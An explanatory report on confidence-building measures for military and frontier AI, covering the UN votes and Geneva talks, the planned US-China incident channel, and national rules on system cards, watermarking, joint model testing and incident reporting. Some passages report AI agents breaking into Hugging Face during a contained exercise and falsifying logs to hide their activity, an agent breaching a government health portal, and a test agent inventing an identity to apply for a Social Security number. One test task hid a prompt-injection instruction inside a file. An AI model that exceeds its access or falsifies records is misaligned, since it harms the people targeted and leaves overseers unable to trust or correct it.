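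In February 2025 UNODA asked every member state for its views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. By the April deadline 31 states had replied, about one in six, along with the European Union and eighteen organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and Microsoft. The replies fill most of the 151 pages of the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 2025).

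Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. North Korea and the United States did not, and about seven months later the United States voted against the second resolution.

Several states warned that AI could lead to misunderstanding and unintended escalation, either by speeding up operations or by failing. Horowitz and Scharre made a similar argument in 2021. The summary of states' views does not attribute opinions to particular governments, but the annex includes each reply in full, so Indian and Pakistani officials can read each other's replies.

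This only slightly matches the baseline proposal that governments publish their policies on military AI. The Assembly had asked for states' views on the technology, and a government can discuss risks in general without revealing how it approves a weapon. Some states did describe their own efforts to use AI in defence.

The report lists transparency and confidence-building measures among eleven priorities for dialogue, and recommends that states develop such measures regionally. It is more explicit about confidence-building measures than paragraph 9 of the resolution that followed. Regional measures have precedents in Europe and could suit neighbours such as India and Pakistan, or Greece and Turkey. They would be much less useful to the United States and China, which belong to different regions.

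Researchers could influence this document directly through submissions. UNIDIR, which had published Puscas's catalog, sent one, as did the Global Commission on REAIM, of which Horowitz was a member. But CBMs were a natural subject for a report on international security, so the term's appearance does not prove that it came from either submission.

### How states voted

| | 79/239 (2024) | 80/58 (2025) |
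|---|---|---|
| First Committee: for, against, abstaining | 165, 2, 6 | 163, 5, 5 |
| General Assembly: for, against, abstaining | 159, 2, 5 | 167, 5, 5 |
| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |

In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against the text in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against it in the Assembly. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, and China voted in favour. Support in the Assembly rose by eight votes even though the United States had changed sides.

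The sponsors presented the resolution as one step in a gradual process. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out a national approach, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," the delegate said, because states should define one together as their understanding grew. South Korea's delegate wanted to keep up the momentum from a Security Council debate on AI that September, which about 80 states and observers had joined. More than 60 states co-sponsored the draft.

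The open endpoint helped the sponsors win votes, since a government could support the process without accepting any particular outcome, but it alarmed the United States. The US delegate said that the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over AI and over American forces, and that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Paragraphs 9 and 10 gave no one such control. The United States was objecting to where the talks might lead, and in that sense it may have taken the sponsors' step-by-step plan more seriously than many of the plan's supporters did.

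The American delegate also objected that the text applied international human rights law to military AI. This objection cannot explain the change of vote, because the 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, did the same. The written version of the American explanation also leaves it out. India shared the legal objection, but abstained on the two paragraphs concerned and voted for the resolution as a whole.

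The United States was not refusing all UN talks on security and technology. On the same morning, it joined a consensus in favour of a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security, although officials estimated that the mechanism would cost nearly $1 million in 2026 alone. It complained about references to gender and development and warned against "exorbitant" costs, but did not block the text. Its opposition seems to be specific to AI, where the Trump administration thinks the UN could only slow America down.

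The American delegate said that Washington welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, but its later actions only partly support this. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the REAIM summit's text, which had nothing to do with UN control. In September 2026 it agreed to an incident channel with China. Washington therefore seems to prefer dealing directly with a rival to meeting with many states. At the Security Council that month, the US representative again opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, as CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

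Russia's objections were different. Its delegate said that the sponsors exaggerated the risks of AI and were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" by using the idea of responsible use, which is not in humanitarian law. He also thought the Geneva meeting was unnecessary because the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. He cited the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons as a warning, saying that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions there. Bruun and colleagues count 96 states at those consultations, about half the UN membership.

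Some governments that voted yes found the resolution too weak. Mexico regretted that the sponsors had resisted clear language on human control, and it disliked the word "responsible" because states had never agreed what it meant. Egypt thought the text gave AI's benefits the same weight as its dangers.

The committee also voted separately on fourteen paragraphs and kept them all, each with at least 143 votes in favor. Paragraph 10, on the format of the three-day meeting, drew the most opposition, with four votes against. The few critics included two of the three military powers whose AI systems most worry other governments.

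### What happened in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were the first UN gathering devoted to AI in the military domain, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The opening session was meant to establish "a shared baseline for discussion", according to the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

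The United States did not attend. Experts described uses of AI such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used that spring to help identify targets in Iran, but no American delegate was there to tell the others how people had checked its suggestions. CBMs are supposed to provide that kind of information.

In a session on possible responses, participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary steps, including information exchanges and a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Many participants stressed that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Irma Arguello, who spoke at the meeting, covered incident communication in a later policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, although her main concern was what governments should ask before they buy a military AI system.

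Participants reached no consensus on any of these measures, and Russia rejected anything binding. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months thinking about what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), both at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research institute, thought in *AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum that would include every state and bring together the scattered talks on military AI. They added that this would be difficult because many initiatives already exist and great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

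It is unclear whether the Assembly has continued the process. The First Committee voted on this subject on 6 November 2025, but by late November 2026 it was hard to find any report of a vote on a successor text. That month the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian-sponsored draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the draft concerns only non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It does not continue resolution 80/58 or contribute to CBMs between armed forces.

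A smaller body, the secretary-general's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, is also surveying transparency and confidence-building measures in several fields, including AI. It plans to make its full recommendations in June 2027, according to an interim report on the website of UNIDIR (2026).

### Is discussing a measure the same as taking it up?

The resolutions arguably count as adoption, at least for measures that need many participants. Governments cannot share reports of AI incidents until they agree what an incident is, and the votes of 2025 showed that they do not yet agree what "responsible" use means. Somebody has to convene talks to settle these questions, and such talks can take years. The Helsinki Final Act followed about two years of negotiation, and the UN's permanent mechanism on cyber security grew out of a working group that had met since 2021. On this view, it is too early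 to call diplomacy on military AI a failure because three days of talks produced no hotline.

Talks can also continue for years without producing an agreement. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention for over a decade. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they agreed to spend up to two more years working out the elements of a possible accord, without promising that it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that others might see it less favorably. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had decided it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue". Those talks require consensus, so one state can hold them up. In the Assembly a majority can outvote Russia and the United States, as it did in 2025,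 but it cannot make them attend talks, and a CBM between rivals is of little use if one of them stays away.

If discussing hotlines counted as adopting them, governments would have adopted every proposal that any delegate mentioned in Geneva, and almost no proposal could be classed as ignored.

On the same day as 80/58, the Assembly adopted a resolution on outer space that makes a firmer request. It calls on states to support carrying out the "full range" of conclusions from the 2013 expert group on transparency and CBMs in space, according to the United Nations. That request is no more binding than the ones on AI, and the United States opposed it too. But it refers to a list of measures that experts from different governments had already agreed on, so one could check what each state has done on each measure. Military AI has no such list at the UN, only catalogs by researchers and a report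 that recommends developing measures.

Asking for a discussion of CBMs is therefore a step before uptake for nearly every item on the baseline list. The exception is item 7, regular talks between armed forces and between scholars, because there the discussion is itself the measure. Governments did hold one, but in diluted form. The researchers wanted regular contact, while the Assembly provided for a single meeting, where attendance was voluntary and participants did not have to bring anyone from their armed forces. Because the United States was absent, the meeting also fails the participation test for the rivalry that most concerned the researchers. It passes the operation test, because it took place and outsiders could see that it had. Its durability depends on what the Assembly does next.

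The exchanges also resemble the UN expert group on CBMs for AI that Puscas proposed, an unpopular idea that is not on the baseline list. But states discussed military AI in general at the exchanges. CBMs were one of many topics, and states were not asked to draft any.

A later resolution could go further without being binding. For example, the General Assembly could ask each government to name an office that others could contact about an AI incident, as the OSCE did for cyber security. That request would count as adoption only once governments began to submit names.

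## Do the United States and China now have an AI hotline?

As far as outsiders could tell in late November 2026, the United States and China did not have a working AI hotline. On 25 September they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, the closest that rival powers have come to the crisis hotline on the baseline list. But there was still no public sign that they had chosen the offices to run it, defined an incident or agreed on what one side must tell the other.

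### What a working channel needs

The September agreement could cover two measures on the baseline list, a crisis hotline and incident sharing. A government that has been attacked uses a crisis hotline to question the other side. Under incident sharing, the side whose system failed reports the failure, ideally before anyone asks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, describes it mainly as a way to send warnings, which is closer to incident sharing.

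The catalogs offered little detail on how either would run. Shoker and colleagues left open what would count as an incident and how to protect trade secrets, and Washington and Beijing need to settle both questions for a channel between them. They also need to name contacts, so that a message reaches someone with authority, and test the channel regularly, as the OSCE does with its cyber network.

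The American and Soviet governments settled much of this before their hotline opened in 1963. Their agreement of 20 June had an annex specifying the telegraph circuit, its route and a radio backup. The line opened on 30 August, about ten weeks later, and its operators exchanged test messages every hour. By that standard the AI channel was not yet late in November 2026, but the American and Chinese governments had published far less about how it would work.

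### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had arranged at Woodside. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, although the two presidents made their statement on nuclear launch decisions that November.

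Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two summits together produced agreements to improve communication on AI-related risks. Shortly before the Washington summit, on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Under the proposal, each government would notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

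This discussion took place during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, which probably helped, since China had complained in Geneva about American restrictions.

Trump did not want much more than a warning channel. Before the summit, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel suited him because it does not limit what either country's companies can build.

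### Two texts and two names

The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet from the night of 25 September. China's State Council, or cabinet, published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | State Council |
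|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

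"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump uses it as another name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt his term. The State Council did not use it, but the difference would matter only if one government later argued that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI failure.

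The two texts are almost identical on the channel itself, which is better evidence of Chinese consent than there was for the 2024 nuclear statement, whose published wording came from the White House alone. But both governments promised only to establish a channel. A week later, the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose, which suggests that the details remained to be negotiated.

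The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That separate effort may be more useful than the AI channel if an autonomous ship fires on a foreign vessel, the accident that worried Horowitz and Scharre. Naval commanders would need an explanation within minutes, but the officials leading the AI talks, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, are responsible for economic policy.

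Neither government presented the agreement as a step towards international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the arrangement reflected the narrow American approach more than the broad, multilateral one China had supported. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's Chinese-language service, 2026). Because the agreement is so narrow, each government could accept it without changing its position on the UN.

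### Who calls whom, and about what?

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were who would be at each end of a hotline and how the governments would define an incident. He wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested very different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Two hypothetical cases show how far apart these thresholds are:

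| Suggested trigger | An agent enters a foreign government website but does no damage | An accidental AI cyberattack closes a foreign hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Possible threat to national security (US proposal) | Unclear | Probably |
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes |

With a high threshold, the first warning might arrive only after the damage is done. With a low one, officials could get so many trivial messages that they might neglect them, as many officials neglect other countries' biological weapons returns.

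Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government cannot warn its rival about an accident it has not heard of. If companies have to report only catastrophes, officials will have no smaller incidents to pass on. Some jurisdictions have begun to write incident-reporting rules.

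Even a strict reporting law would not guarantee a quick warning. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a contained safety exercise. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. If the target had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have given Beijing an accurate account for about a week, even over a reliable hotline.

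During that week Beijing might have had to guess. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by AFP, researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel would deliver an explanation quickly, but a government that had ordered an attack could also use it to call the attack an accident. The other side would want evidence, most obviously the records of what the agents did. But the agents that entered Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported.

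A full explanation might also require a government to reveal what an unreleased model can do, or which software flaw it exploited, to the rival most able to use that information. Triolo thought that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

He expected the work to require dedicated technical staff, in either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible if technical staff handle routine cases and can quickly pass the gravest ones to the leaders. The staff would also need permission to answer, as the refused call of 2023 showed.

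### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said both governments had agreed to open a direct line for warnings about grave AI failures, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased him as saying the two governments were still setting it up, so the line was unfinished by either account.

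Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Exchanging testing practices would partly match the baseline proposal for shared testing standards, although that proposal mainly concerned military systems. It would be weaker than agreeing on what counts as adequate testing, and in November the exchange was still an expectation.

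Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China believes it can still catch up with the United States in AI.

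Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

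American officials described the results more ambitiously after they returned. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but the governments did not include it in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these statements indicates that the incident channel had opened.

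It is also uncertain whether the exchange due in November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed a dialogue for the 27th and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants. It did not name the month, though its reference to Bessent's speech on the 10th points to November. A commentary by Abiri (2026) in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, published on 24 November, had a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for that month. By the end of November, reports of the meeting or its results were hard to find. Even if the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the exchange, a short summit covering trade, Taiwan and Iran would be a poor substitute for a working session on AI.

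The measures that the two governments have discussed have not all reached the same stage:

| Measure | Furthest stage with public evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Held | Geneva in May 2024; New York in September 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Published texts of both governments |
| Exchange of testing practices | Announced | Bessent's stated expectation |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Announced | Bessent's account, with no written text |
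| Joint guardrails | Announced | Trump's remarks |

The channel easily passes the participation test, because a hotline between the United States and China needs no other members. The agreement's content is vaguer than the proposal's, and the channel has not passed the operation test. By late November 2026, governments had therefore adopted the hotline proposal in diluted form. The channel would pass the operation test if two officials answered a test call and both governments acknowledged it.

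It is too early to tell whether the arrangement will last, but it has survived one dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The presidents still met and promised to cooperate on AI. Trade may cause the next difficulty, because the same officials handle both trade and AI, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

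### Did the catalogs or the hacks bring it about?

Horowitz and Scharre suggested a crisis hotline in January 2021, and Shoker and colleagues proposed both hotlines and incident sharing in 2023. The United States made its offer in September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Between those two events, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The hacks are therefore a more likely immediate cause of the offer than proposals that had been available for years.

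The design also suits incidents like the hacks. Horowitz and Scharre worried mainly that armed forces would misread each other's autonomous weapons. Bessent proposed warnings about AI incidents that could threaten national security, which would include a civilian company losing control of its agents. His proposal is closer to the 2023 one, in which participants asked for reports of dangerous failures and misuse. But anyone who had read about the summer's events could have had the same idea.

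The hacks are only a partial explanation. The two governments had discussed AI risks in 2024, and Trump and Xi had held their first summit of 2026 before the July attack. In November, Bessent cited general concerns about shared risks and misunderstanding. Trump also dismissed fears that AI threatened human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, so he was evidently not responding to every warning. Chan thought Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. Both presidents may also have wanted an agreement they could announce while their dispute over chips continued.

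There is little direct evidence that the catalogs influenced the negotiators. McGuire, a former official, used the researchers' term when he said that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, but he was commenting on the talks, not conducting them. The idea of a hotline is too well known to trace to a recent source. Some observers immediately compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which both governments could have copied without reading any work on AI.

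## What became of the other proposals?

Governments have acted on most of the measures addressed to AI developers, but mainly through laws that protect their own public. Companies must now document their models in Europe and California, label AI-generated content in Europe and China, and report certain accidents to officials. None of these rules requires anyone to inform a rival government. National institutes have also tested AI models together. Two of the proposals for armed forces, rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles and markings for those vehicles, do not appear in the main official texts on military AI.

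| Baseline measure | Rule or programme | Start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| System cards; incident sharing | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| System cards; incident sharing | New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
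| Provenance and watermarks | China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | In force |
| Provenance and watermarks | EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | In force; older systems have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Incident sharing | EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Joint red teaming; shared evaluations | Tests by a network of national institutes | November 2024 | Three joint tests; first guidance in July 2026 |

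### System cards

California's law comes closest to what the 2023 workshop proposed. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new one, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can meet these requirements in a system card it would have published anyway.

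Shoker and colleagues complained that many system cards were posted on code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which policymakers seldom visit, and in formats that outsiders found hard to read. California requires companies to publish the report conspicuously on their own websites, but this doesn't address the hard-to-read formats.

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had to meet EU documentation requirements since August 2025, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) notes. They must record how they trained and tested a model and give that record to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator, on request. The law requires them to publish only a summary of the training data, so EU officials can learn a good deal about a model that Chinese officials cannot.

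The AI Office also meets companies that have signed a voluntary code for these models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors have begun to do so. The office replied that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. A foreign government reading about a company's safeguards would want to know whether they were subject to such a clause.

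The workshop also wanted cards for defence systems, but the laws require almost nothing here. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Shoker and colleagues gave the example of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon. The description caused considerable controversy because outsiders could not tell how much the drone had done by itself. Neither law would require a document that settles such a dispute.

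### Provenance and watermarks

China has gone further than the EU towards making AI-generated material traceable. Under its labelling measures, online services must put a visible or audible label on such content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

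The EU requires AI-generated content to carry a mark showing that a machine made it, but the mark need not identify the company behind the machine. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must make artificial text, audio, images and video detectable by technical means that are effective, interoperable and robust where feasible, as Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) explains. Separately, companies and others who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

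A voluntary code published in June 2026 describes how to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The Commission judged the code adequate but said that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so regulators can still examine what signatories do (Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, 2026). Breaching Article 50 can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

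Participants in the 2023 workshop thought watermarks were mostly useful for realistic images, because methods for text were new. Uuk reports that, three years later, Anthropic described how it would mark the text its Claude models write.

These rules also apply to foreign companies, though diplomats never negotiated this. A Chinese company that offers a video generator in Europe must mark its output there, and a European company that runs one in China must follow the Chinese rules. Some companies will probably find it easier to mark everything. But China's national standard prescribes its own metadata format, so an official checking a suspicious video would need software that can read more than one kind of mark.

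The laws do least about the forgeries that most worried the workshop. Participants wanted states to use provenance techniques in their own diplomatic and security work, but the European exemption for national security excludes that work, and the Chinese measures are written for online services. Shoker and colleagues also observed that some states prefer technologies because their use is hard to trace. A military intelligence service that wanted to fake a surrender order, like the one in the fake 2022 video of President Zelenskyy, could use a model that adds no mark.

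### Joint tests by national institutes

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's joint tests are the closest match to the workshop's proposals for joint red teaming and shared evaluations.

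The first test was a rehearsal. American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks during October and November 2024. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same answer. They did not, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows:

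| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and output logs and traced the gap in mathematics scores to how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. Singapore then corrected its score. The reading scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent longer improving theirs. An F1 score combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.

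This result matters for confidence-building because two governments that tested a model separately could reach different conclusions without either lying, and each might suspect the other of hiding something. The three institutes resolved the mathematics dispute by showing each other their code, which rivals would be less willing to do.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists six other participants, not including the United States. The third test had nine participants, again without the United States, and studied AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber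 security.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a false passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file the agent had to read that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Human annotators judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and two other models judged the same records.

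One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, whereas some categories in the previous exercise, on conversation, had reached about 99%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, so the low figures don't mean that most failures were harmful. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and considered the figures less important than what they learned about testing.

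Agreeing on what counts as safe proved difficult even among friendly governments. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The models acting as judges disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some agents also recognized that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

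The published findings do not name the models. That is reasonable in a study of method, but it means a foreign government can't use the results to judge any particular American or Chinese product. In late 2024, American and British officials jointly tested named products, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. That was closer to the proposal for joint red teaming, although the two governments are close allies.

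In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They completed their first guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and finding out how much a model can do (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The United States was still a member, and the guidance builds on an American document. By late 2026 reports of a fourth joint test were hard to find.

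Test questions have proved harder to exchange than methods. The Canadian institute now recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, because publication could help wrongdoers and let developers train their models on the answers.

The American institute, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has followed a similar policy. It worked with Scale AI to develop a set of 600 chemistry questions and tested about 30 models on them. The models often identified a possible harmful use of a question and answered it anyway. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the developers had kept the data private so that no model could have been exposed to it. Such a test works only while it is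 secret, so the workshop's proposal to share this kind of material with rivals may conflict with good testing practice as well as with export rules.

### Incident reporting

Lawmakers have created duties to report dangerous failures, but each jurisdiction collects its own reports instead of contributing to the common database that the workshop proposed.

In California a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law will set a 72-hour limit. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending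 on the harm, such as 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Europe also plans reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cyber incidents within hours. This rule would cover some accidents with AI agents, but only as cyber incidents.

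California defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have hurt anyone. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, unless they do so in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case would qualify.

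Reports to the Californian office are exempt from public records requests. The office may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without names. The United States could use facts from these reports to warn China about an accident through the incident channel agreed in September, but no rule requires that the information reach China. The proposal has therefore been adopted in diluted form, with each government building its own collection of reports.

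### Is a domestic law a confidence-building measure?

Shoker and colleagues give arguments for both answers. They distinguished CBMs from domestic rules that govern "the relationship between companies and consumers", but acknowledged that the two overlap.

Suppose a company in San Francisco releases a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company files the report that California requires, describing the tests that revealed this ability and saying that it will restrict access. An analyst at a Chinese ministry reads the report the same day.

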